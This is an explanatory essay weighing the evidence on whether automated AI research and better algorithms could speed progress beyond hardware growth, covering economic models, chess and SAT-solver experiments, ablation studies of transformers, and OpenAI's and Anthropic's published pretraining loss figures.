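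They set σ to 0.7, an estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing. They argue that at this value, an acceleration driven by software would fizzle out before efficiency had improved even tenfold. They concede that this evidence is poor and that AI research could be an exception.

Algorithms have improved about as fast as hardware has grown, but research labor grew too, so the growth rates cannot establish which of them was responsible. Ryan Greenblatt, in a post titled *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, estimated that algorithms improved three- to fourfold a year while a company's hardware grew fourfold and its effective research labor 1.6-fold. If labor produced all of the improvement, each doubling of labor brought two to three doublings of efficiency, and a software-only singularity looks likely.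 If hardware produced nearly all of it, extra labor would add little.

### The case for software running ahead

Tom Davidson replied to Erdil and Barnett in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of very advanced AI. He argued that the manufacturing figure is a poor guide because it comes from studies in which the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. Those studies measured the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers smarter or faster at thinking. Estimates of σ over longer periods tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because companies reorganize around whichever input is plentiful. Automated researchers might reorganize in days.

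Davidson also found the implied ceiling too low to believe. With σ around 0.7 and equal weights, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast as today. He thought any ceiling below ten times today's pace was implausible, since such researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and improve every part of the software. He based this on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, not on measurement, and he acknowledged that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling.

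His most important argument is that research requires experiments, and a fixed stock of chips can run more of them as algorithms improve. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, and twice as many AI researchers. If both inputs double, research output doubles whatever the value of σ, and the compute ceiling disappears.

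That works only if the extra experiments are informative. A more efficient algorithm also makes the largest training run more capable. If only experiments that use, say, 1% of the company's compute show what will work at the frontier, better algorithms do not increase the number it can run. Davidson answered that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, but algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence that progress does not strictly depend on such experiments. But total compute grew very fast throughout those years, so the evidence does not show what would happen to progress if hardware stopped growing.

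Whitfill and Wu include this question in their alternative model. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth the size of the largest, they can do a thousand times as many useful experiments. Much of the dispute about σ is therefore about how well small tests predict large runs, and whether AI researchers would get better at predicting them. The costly checks that Altman says OpenAI does before a large run suggest that small tests are not yet enough.

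Davidson guessed that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, so that compute would hold back an explosion only in its later stages. But the difference between those values shows up fairly early, since in the worked example a 1,000-fold rise in labor gives 10 times the output at 0.83 and 32 times at 1. He put the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware, at 10% to 40%. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that, once AI has automated AI research, more than three years' worth of progress at recent rates would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would.

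Ho and Whitfill (2025) later showed in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI, that σ = 1 may not be enough for Davidson's case. Their estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all have central values above 1, which favors an explosion if labor is the only input. But they estimate from AI companies' spending that compute has a weight of about two-thirds in research. In a Cobb-Douglas model with fixed compute, that divides every estimate of r by three, which puts them all below 1. Davidson had also assumed σ = 1 but judged the returns "comfortably good enough", so the two sides also disagree about how to count compute when it is neither a strict limit nor easy to replace.

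Ho and Whitfill put little trust in their own numbers. One of their measures of research input is the number of published papers on language, which misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in transformers, which came from computer vision. They also assume that software improved at a constant rate. They argue that researchers would now learn more from controlled experiments than from further modeling. One such experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each group discovers.

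### Other inputs that can run short

Besides labor and experimental compute, Cunningham and colleagues model three other inputs that could limit progress: data, the inference compute that runs AI systems that do research, and the training compute that turns better algorithms into more capable models. Data could matter most if one author they cite is right that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering pretraining text probably gives a one-time boost, but AI systems might help build the tasks and graders for reinforcement learning. Inference and experiments compete for the same chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

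To estimate whether AI progress can already sustain itself, they set the returns to research at 1, because efficiency and research inputs both grew about threefold a year. A 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to accelerate with no growth in staff or hardware, those 6.5 points have to raise research productivity by more than 2.7-fold, or roughly 15% a point. They estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported getting four times as much done with AI. Spread over the 16 points gained since early 2025, that increase is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold.

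This calculation is rough, and reasonable changes to it can reverse the conclusion. If algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, which is the Epoch AI essay's best guess when later training stages are included, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, the actual figure would be about 4%. They also expect the actual figure to be rising. The calculation somewhat supports the view that AI progress still depends on growth in hardware and staff, but it does not rule out a change soon.

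Training compute could become the limit even if research goes very well. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula: capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If algorithm quality is 100 and compute is 10, capability is 100. Better algorithms then add nothing, but raising compute to 100 raises capability to 10,000. This is the reverse of a hardware overhang, because there are more ideas than the hardware can use. Their evidence is that past algorithmic gains were larger in big training runs than in small ones. But they also suggest that researchers may have found methods that favor big runs because they expected ever larger clusters. If hardware stopped growing, researchers could look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do.

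Time can also be a limiting input. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) argues that most growth models let progress become arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at once. No number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try changes, see the results and try again. A training run likewise consists of steps that must wait for earlier steps. More chips allow more runs side by side, but shortening each run takes faster chips or other technical advances. Trammell concludes that an explosion in technological progress would proceed as in the usual models if methods for dividing and coordinating research improved as fast as the number of AI researchers grew. If they improved more slowly, the explosion would be slower or might not happen. Hardly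 anybody has measured how fast these methods improve.

Hardware need not stay fixed. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add a loop in which AI raises economic output and the economy pays for more research. In a simple simulation that fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes explosive within six years. Bottlenecks do not change that result if automation spreads fast enough. Erdil and Barnett likewise expect AI to accelerate growth through broad automation, which could include the chip supply chain. Economists on both sides can therefore imagine AI helping to remove a hardware shortage, but they disagree about how far AI could advance before the new hardware arrived.

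These models provide less confirmation than the same number of independent models would. Whitfill and Davidson each worked on three of them, and most use the same few estimates of staff, compute and algorithmic efficiency.

The most recent model, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), includes only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out limits from training and experiments. Fixed hardware still matters, because if AI learns to do more kinds of research work without needing less compute to run, the same chips have to cover more tasks and the number of automated researchers does not grow. Sustained acceleration therefore requires sufficiently fast progress both in automating the remaining human tasks and in making AI more efficient.

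Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He does not treat this share as a probability, and a limit on experiments would tend to lower it. The main uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves. Acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that growth differ by a factor of ten.

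## Experiments that separate better methods from more hardware

AI developers have improved their methods and added hardware at the same time, so the total progress cannot show how much each contributed. Researchers can separate the two by running a new method on old hardware or an old method on new hardware.

### Chess and logic problems

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang* (hippke, 2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated how small a computer would have been enough with a better program. Hippke had Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, play about 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older programs. He slowed it by limiting how many positions it could examine, and used old benchmarks to convert those limits into the speeds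 of old computers. Stockfish still reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at the speed of a 486, an ordinary desktop computer of 1994.

hippke put the gain from better methods at two to three orders of magnitude in compute, or about ten years of hardware progress. That is a direct measurement of an overhang from better methods, because the hardware stays fixed and only the program changes. With Stockfish, a desktop computer could have matched the champion three years before the supercomputer did.

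The test has some weaknesses. hippke did not use a real 486, and he allowed the program 1 GB of memory, which he acknowledged was almost unheard of on such a machine. The new program's advantage also shrank on still slower computers. Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish for the same rating on slow machines, and the larger networks might not run on them at all. If powerful AI needs a lot of memory or special chips, old computers without them do not add to the overhang.

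Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed two tests in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) to find how much of the improvement in chess programs came from programs that are better on any machine, and how much came from adapting programs to bigger machines. The first test measures how little compute a new program needs to beat an old one running on old hardware. The second measures how much compute an old program needs to match a new one running on modern hardware.

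hippke tried the second test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Rebel 6, a leading program of an earlier generation, lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish, so the result could not show how large the gap was. He then compared two versions of Stockfish released about eight years apart. The older one needed 32 times as much compute to match the newer one, while a good desktop processor had become only about eight times as fast. He credited better methods with 50% to 70% of the improvement, though he had tested only very short games. A 32-fold gain over eight years is about 1.5-fold a year, which is slower than most estimates for language models.

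For *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran a similar test on a real computer from 1999. They used programs that decide whether any combination of true and false values makes a long logical formula true. Each program had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

| Problems solved | On a 1999 computer | On a 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three programs from 1996–2003 | 73 | 93 |
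| Best of three programs from 2016–2019 | 106 | 195 |

New hardware alone added 20 problems and new software alone added 33, but the two together added 122. One of the old programs solved only three more problems on the new computer, while each of the new programs solved at least 82 more. Hardware and methods were complements here, so most of the gain does not belong to either one. (The elasticity of substitution in the economic models is a different quantity, since it compares hardware with researchers.)

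Chess may be a poor guide to AI in general. The chess and logic tests both measure the compute needed to run a finished program, while the dispute about AI is largely about the compute needed to train one. Christiano also warned that chess programmers get some of their knowledge from big computers, for example by having programs play very large numbers of games. Later hardware may therefore account for some of Stockfish's strength on a 486. The experiment is good evidence that old hardware could run a much better method, but not that anybody could have found that method in 1994. One reader objected that chess has a long and consistent record only because its progress was slow and steady, whereas other problems have had a single huge breakthrough or almost none.

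### The older estimate for language models

The best-known estimate for language models, a gain of about threefold a year from better methods, comes from historical records rather than an experiment. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which parameters and training text both became more effective at a constant rate each year. Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023, they estimated that better methods were equivalent to about a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. But their data contained no directly observed gain of even 10,000-fold, and they warned that they had ignored how a method's benefit can change with scale.

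Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, also questioned the 2024 analysis's assumption that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. A company can test its methods in small experiments before deciding how large a training run to buy. If a company with better methods can produce the leading model without using much data, a statistical fit will understate how much data helps and overstate how fast methods improve.

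Experiments that keep the method fixed give an exponent of about 0.37 for the effect of more data, while the 2024 fit gave about 0.04. From this difference, Whitfill first roughly estimated that the analysis overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. If that applied to the whole estimate, a threefold annual gain would become about 13%. He stressed that the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and that selection could bias the result the other way.

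Ho himself later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that this criticism was potentially devastating. He still thinks that efficiency rises several-fold a year, because other estimation methods also give fast rates, but he no longer trusts any particular number. The threefold figure now matters mainly because later researchers set out to test it.

### Removing innovations one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss.

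They began with a very small transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| A newer activation function (the formula that transforms values inside each layer) | 1.17-fold |
| A newer way to represent the position of each token | 1.44-fold |
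| Rescaling values before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| A better optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters during training) | 1.67-fold |
| A different schedule for the size of those adjustments | Less than 1.05-fold |

When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes made since 2017 at once, the model became only 1.33 times less efficient, whereas multiplying the effects of reversing each one separately gives 3.55. An old component may work worse in a modern model than in the one it was designed for, so a test that removes one part at a time can exaggerate what that part contributed.

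They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and carries a running summary forward. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens directly. At this small scale, switching from the LSTM to the modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain. Adding published estimates for better data, better division of text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token) raised the total to about 76-fold. That still left a gap of roughly 290-fold.

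### Gains that grow with scale

To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The reducible loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the modern transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is training compute. For a transformer with its older components restored, the exponent was −0.089. Most of the improvement in scaling therefore came from the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, and very little came from later changes to the transformer.

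The small difference between the two exponents matters more as compute grows. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold rise in compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets and several hundredfold at 2023 budgets.

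The Chinchilla rebalancing was the other change that mattered more at large scale. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, the Chinchilla researchers found that both should grow about equally, to roughly 3.2 times as much each. The older rule becomes less efficient as compute grows, because it makes models ever larger relative to the text they learn from. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from rebalancing using the published scaling laws instead of measuring it, and they could not tell which rule many developers had followed.

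For a training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023, they estimated

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The first two factors multiply to about 1,300. Measured in doublings, they make up 88% of the total gain. The remaining factors together gave only a 2.6-fold gain at any scale.

This changes what the historical trend means. Suppose researchers had invented nothing after the transformer in 2017. Its advantage over the LSTM would still have grown as companies bought more hardware. Anyone who fitted a trend would have seen efficiency rise every year and credited new ideas, when the gain came from running the same architecture on more chips. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, increasingly large mixture-of-experts models gain about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but nothing relative to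 ordinary transformers.

By the same estimates, a developer whose training compute had stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from all these methods. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) makes a similar comparison with figures from an earlier version of the study. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for developers whose training compute kept growing, doubling every seven months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months, and most of that gain came from the transformer.

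Past efficiency trends therefore probably overstate how fast methods would improve if hardware stopped growing. A large overhang on existing clusters is still possible, but it would require another invention like the transformer. There has been one such invention in about a decade, which is a poor basis for predicting when the next will come.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The main weakness of the study is that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated far beyond their measurements. They ran the LSTMs at less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and extended the results to budgets about 100,000 times as large. Ho objected in Epoch AI's newsletter that the way gains depend on scale might itself change over such a range. Gundlach and colleagues also found that changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction made the estimated total gain range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The LSTM-to-transformer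 switch and the Chinchilla rebalancing still made up most of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so the concentration of the gains in these two changes is more certain than their total size.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs. With better settings, it might have kept up with the transformer for longer.

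Forethought argues that the study could instead understate how much gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts models gave a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two papers in which the gain rose with compute. One estimated a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP, while the other estimated a much larger gain, 20-fold, at only 10²⁰ FLOP.

Better data is another possible source of the missing gain, but Gundlach and colleagues did not test it. Patel and Han (2026) did, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined each year's published model design with each year's public training text, from 2019 to 2025. They compared the combinations at equal compute, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text gave a 12-fold gain over the six years, and better model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. The newest text and design together gave a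 15-fold gain, or about 1.57-fold a year. A threefold gain each year would have produced a total gain of more than 700-fold.

Patel and Han give several reasons for their much lower result. Their runs were too small to benefit from some of the newer designs, and they did not test better tokenizers or text written by other models. They also argue that model research mattered mainly because it made large runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting it into the available memory. Experiments with only small runs do not show that benefit. If so, better methods and more hardware were again complements, because researchers had to solve those problems before companies could make good use of more chips.

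The gain from better text might be smaller at the frontier, since a large model has room to learn from text that would waste a small model's capacity. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering helped at small scale but hurt when there was enough compute. If that is right, part of the 12-fold gain would disappear on a big cluster, whereas the transformer's gain grows with scale.

None of these experiments covers reinforcement learning or other training after pretraining, which has produced many recent gains. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably depend on scale too, because a model has to succeed at some attempts before training can reinforce them, but it found no conclusive evidence. Ho notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale cannot easily explain. He thinks better data is the more likely cause.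 The study by Gundlach and colleagues also covers innovations only through 2023, well before the unusually fast fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026.

### How much hardware the discoveries took

Discovering a method may not require a large cluster, even if the method works best on one. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models whose developers had described their training in detail. Where the paper that introduced an innovation gave enough information, Barnett added up the compute used in all its experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware.

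The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight chips with a combined speed of 85 trillion FLOP per second. A single H100, the standard Nvidia AI chip of 2023, is more than ten times as fast as all eight combined. FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the transformer's main calculations, used the equivalent of two or three H100s. ZeRO, a way to divide the memory needed for training among many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 but took almost no total computation, because the researchers only had to show that the divided calculation ran properly on many chips. A quarter of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of FLOP.

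Barnett then asked how many of the innovations a hardware limit would have blocked. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out about half of them, and so would a cap on total computation at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concluded that such caps alone would probably not slow the discovery of better methods dramatically. Researchers under a cap could have run smaller experiments or waited longer for results, so the true effect might have been even smaller.

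Barnett counted each innovation equally, so half of the innovations does not mean half of the progress. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the transformer contributed more to progress than all the others combined, and it would have passed under either cap. Its advantage was already visible in their tiny experiments. This is the best experimental support for the discovery premise of the overhang argument, at least for the methods of that period.

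The catalogue also leaves out much of the compute that innovations require. Published papers rarely report failed experiments, and Barnett did not count earlier research that an innovation built on or later tests that confirmed it at scale. He could not include methods that companies keep secret. The compute used for a new innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, he expects the typical innovation of 2028 to take hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Still, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could support 100 projects of that size at once.

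The Chinchilla rebalancing corrected an error in Kaplan's rule that later researchers traced partly to the small size of the models he and his colleagues had tested. More hardware might have exposed the mistake sooner. But Kaplan's team had also left some parameters out of their count and used a training schedule unsuited to small models, and they could have fixed both problems without more chips.

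*Physics of Language Models* (2026) provides a more recent example. It studies Canon layers, small additions to a model that mix information between neighboring tokens. An earlier comparison, using models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, had found no benefit. The later experiments used better text, at least ten times as many tokens, and models with up to 8 billion parameters. In every matched comparison between transformers, the models with Canon layers did better. The researchers could not tell whether the extra tokens or the better text had made the difference, but they had already predicted the benefit from much smaller tests on artificial tasks. A laboratory with little hardware could therefore have found the idea, though it might have dropped it when the first realistic trial showed no benefit.

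Forethought suggests that larger clusters also make good ideas easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, even a badly built version would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin, because the transformer's advantage is so large at today's scale.

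## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's training records show

The experiments on better methods were much smaller than a leading company's training runs, and for years developers published almost nothing about those runs. In November 2026, OpenAI released the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. The loss barely changed for almost three years and then fell steeply. One explanation is a hardware overhang, in which OpenAI had the chips for much larger training runs before it could make good use of them.

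### OpenAI's loss figures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), reported the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, of the company's base models, which have been through pretraining but no later stage. OpenAI measured it on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures help competitors, but he wanted developers to agree on shared limits based on measures like log-perplexity.

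According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 (40%), and a later model at about 0.76 (47%) began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further large gains in ability between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability is about 50%.

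The decline was very uneven. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5, in 2022, and GPT-4, in March 2023. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that it then hardly changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, which reached about 0.88. Loss began falling again with GPT-5.3, but GPT-5.5 only roughly matched GPT-4.5. Most of the overall drop came later, with GPT-6.2, and OpenAI has an internal model with an even lower loss.

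### What a change of slope can show

METR, a research group that measures the abilities of AI systems, analyzed the figures two days after OpenAI published them. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A drop of 0.12 takes about nine months at the later rate and would have taken more than five years at the earlier one.

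They used a two-segment fit, which joins two straight lines at a breakpoint. If t is time and τ (tau) is the breakpoint, the loss L is

L = a − b₁·t before τ

L = a − b₁·τ − b₂·(t − τ) after τ

The constant a is the starting level, and b₁ and b₂ are the yearly falls before and after the break. A computer fits the best pair of lines for each of many values of τ and keeps the combination with the smallest total squared error.

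A commenter on the LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* notes that two lines always fit at least as well as one, because the formula has more numbers to adjust. A better fit therefore doesn't prove that anything changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addresses this by fitting several kinds of curve to only the early models and checking how well each predicts the later ones. It also drops data points to see whether the best curve changes. The break is only nine months old, so there are few later models for such a test. However, Cotra and colleagues left OpenAI's internal model out of the fit, so the break does not depend on the most extreme point.

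Even a real break could take several forms, including a one-time drop in loss and a lasting change in slope. If loss dropped once and then returned to its old slow decline, a two-segment fit to the first few models after the drop could still produce a steep new slope. The two cases lead to very different forecasts, and telling them apart requires data from later models.

The earlier line is also a poor baseline because it averages a fast fall and a long plateau. Its average rate is 0.022 a year, but loss fell more than three times as fast from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If the comparison starts at GPT-4.5 instead, loss fell from 0.88 to 0.76 in under two years, or about 0.07 a year. That is still three times the earlier average, but it looks more like a return to the pace of 2022 and 2023 than a new era.

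Changes in measurement could explain some of the pattern. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one tokenizer divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 950, the average losses per token are 0.90 and about 0.95. *The weighted perplexity benchmark* corrects for this by dividing both totals by the same number of tokens. If OpenAI made no such correction and the newer tokenizer produces fewer tokens, there was more progress during the plateau than the figures show, and the later acceleration was less than sevenfold.

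Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, worries that the whole shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out text. Because OpenAI tests on code, adding more code to the training mix could also lower this loss without improving the model as much at anything else. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) mentions the share of code in the mix as an unglamorous decision that can still bring gains.

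### Larger clusters, AI researchers and better methods

Under the scaling law, if effective compute grows by the same factor every year, reducible loss shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly fall gets slightly smaller. For loss to fall 7.1 times as fast, the new yearly growth factor must be at least the old one raised to the power of 7.1. If the effective compute behind OpenAI's pretraining had been growing threefold a year before the break, it would have had to grow more than 2,000-fold a year afterward. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold, 18-fold would be enough. The second case is much easier to believe, so the size of the break suggests that OpenAI's pretraining had nearly stalled beforehand.

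Larger clusters came online at about the right time. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong post, predicted that the first one-gigawatt sites for a single AI company would arrive in 2026. But *How to update if pre-training is dead*, also on LessWrong, estimates that the largest training systems had already grown about 12-fold every two years since 2022. OpenAI's loss hardly fell during most of that growth, so having more hardware cannot have been enough.

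The drop is also too large for one step up in hardware. The same post treats GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 as roughly one 12-fold step, which lowered the loss by only about 0.03. Another step of the same size would have lowered it to around 0.84, not 0.76. The comparison is rough because the tokenizer may have changed in between and GPT-4.5 may have gained less from its compute than a well-run training run would have.

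AI systems that do research could have produced a lasting acceleration, but they would have had to start early. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest pretraining runs last three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a page of short posts on LessWrong. A model that appeared in February or March 2026 therefore probably began training by the end of 2025, after researchers had settled most of the methods. For AI to have caused the acceleration, it would have had to speed up pretraining research a great deal during 2025. Pachocki also describes an "avalanche" of pretraining advances as still to come, conceivably as soon as 2027. AI may well have helped with the models of late 2026, but it is a weak explanation for the start of the break.

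Better methods and data could account for the size of the drop, because loss fell by more than the extra hardware seems able to explain. They explain its suddenness less well. If a laboratory found many separate improvements and used each one as it came, loss would fall steadily. The trend would bend if one improvement were very large, or if many accumulated before going into the same model.

### A backlog released at once

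gw argues for the second possibility. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its data centers kept growing. It then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research, and moved to larger runs on hardware that was already there. gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

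The dates fit well. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model called Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw dates Spud to around March 2026, about a month after METR's breakpoint, and guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that GPT-6.2 or a closely related model followed five to six months later. That leaves enough time for one large training run of three to four months, or for several overlapping runs.

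OpenAI had trouble with large runs. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute to train it. OpenAI had to spread the run over several clusters and change how it managed training state. The model disappointed many people. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

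Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes a decision about priorities, whereas gw describes a failure. OpenAI prioritized post-training (reinforcement learning and the other stages after pretraining) because extra compute brought larger gains there. It could not quickly scale post-training to the size of GPT-4.5's pretraining, so GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Counting experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5. Both accounts could be true, since a company having trouble with large pretraining runs has more reason to spend its effort elsewhere.

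Either history implies an overhang for training, because OpenAI's training runs were smaller than its hardware and money would have allowed. Its pretraining loss stayed flat in 2024 and 2025, but not for lack of chips. When OpenAI returned to large pretraining runs, loss fell within months, much sooner than a company could plan and build a new data center. This is probably the best recent example of what the overhang argument describes.

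The overhang was modest, though. If OpenAI's pretraining runs did not grow for two years while the largest clusters grew 12-fold, the hardware could have supported runs about 12 times larger. By the rough comparison with GPT-4.5, an overhang of that size accounts for perhaps a quarter of the later drop in loss, and the delayed research accounts for most of the rest. The overhang was also temporary. Once OpenAI's runs made full use of its hardware, they would again need new clusters, or chips taken from other work, to grow further.

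OpenAI was using the chips outside pretraining for experiments, post-training and serving customers, so any chip it moved to pretraining was no longer available for that work. The backlog also gives only limited support to the discovery premise, that researchers can find the decisive method with the hardware they already have. Part of what OpenAI had to learn was how to keep a very large run working, which is hard to learn without a very large cluster.

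### Anthropic's loss curve

A backlog at OpenAI should not change the slope of another company's loss curve, so Anthropic's record is a useful check. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Each company tests its models on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves can be compared, not their levels (oaoage, *Anthropic の研究*, 2026).

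Loss falls over time at both companies, but this does not establish that Anthropic's curve has the same break as OpenAI's, since loss would also fall without one. If Anthropic's curve also bends sharply in early 2026, that would count against gw, because OpenAI's private difficulties could not have caused it. Newer chips or AI help with research would then be more likely explanations. If Anthropic's loss fell steadily through the same months, the backlog would be the most natural explanation for OpenAI's break.

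### Nearly the same loss, 22 points apart

Kaplan objects to loss as a measure of progress mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage lists several of the examples from his post. The capability scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
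| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss because OpenAI measures loss at the end of pretraining, when their base models predict text about equally well. OpenAI then trained o3 much more heavily with reinforcement learning, which taught it to reason at length, check its steps and try another approach when one failed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap to reinforcement learning.

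Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the Epoch index rises about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. If that rate also holds for Anthropic's version of the index, OpenAI would have needed roughly 30 times the compute to gain the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 by scaling alone. GPT-4.5, which came from a much larger pretraining run, scored 10 points above GPT-4o but 12 below o3.

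Anthropic's models show a similar effect on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

This is good evidence for an overhang from better methods. In 2024, a base model at GPT-4o's level could already support a far more capable system than GPT-4o, and OpenAI got that system by changing what it did after pretraining, without a better base model. But reinforcement learning also takes compute, and a model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers takes more compute to run. The comparison of losses doesn't show how much extra hardware the improvement took.

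### The capability breaks of 2024 and 2025

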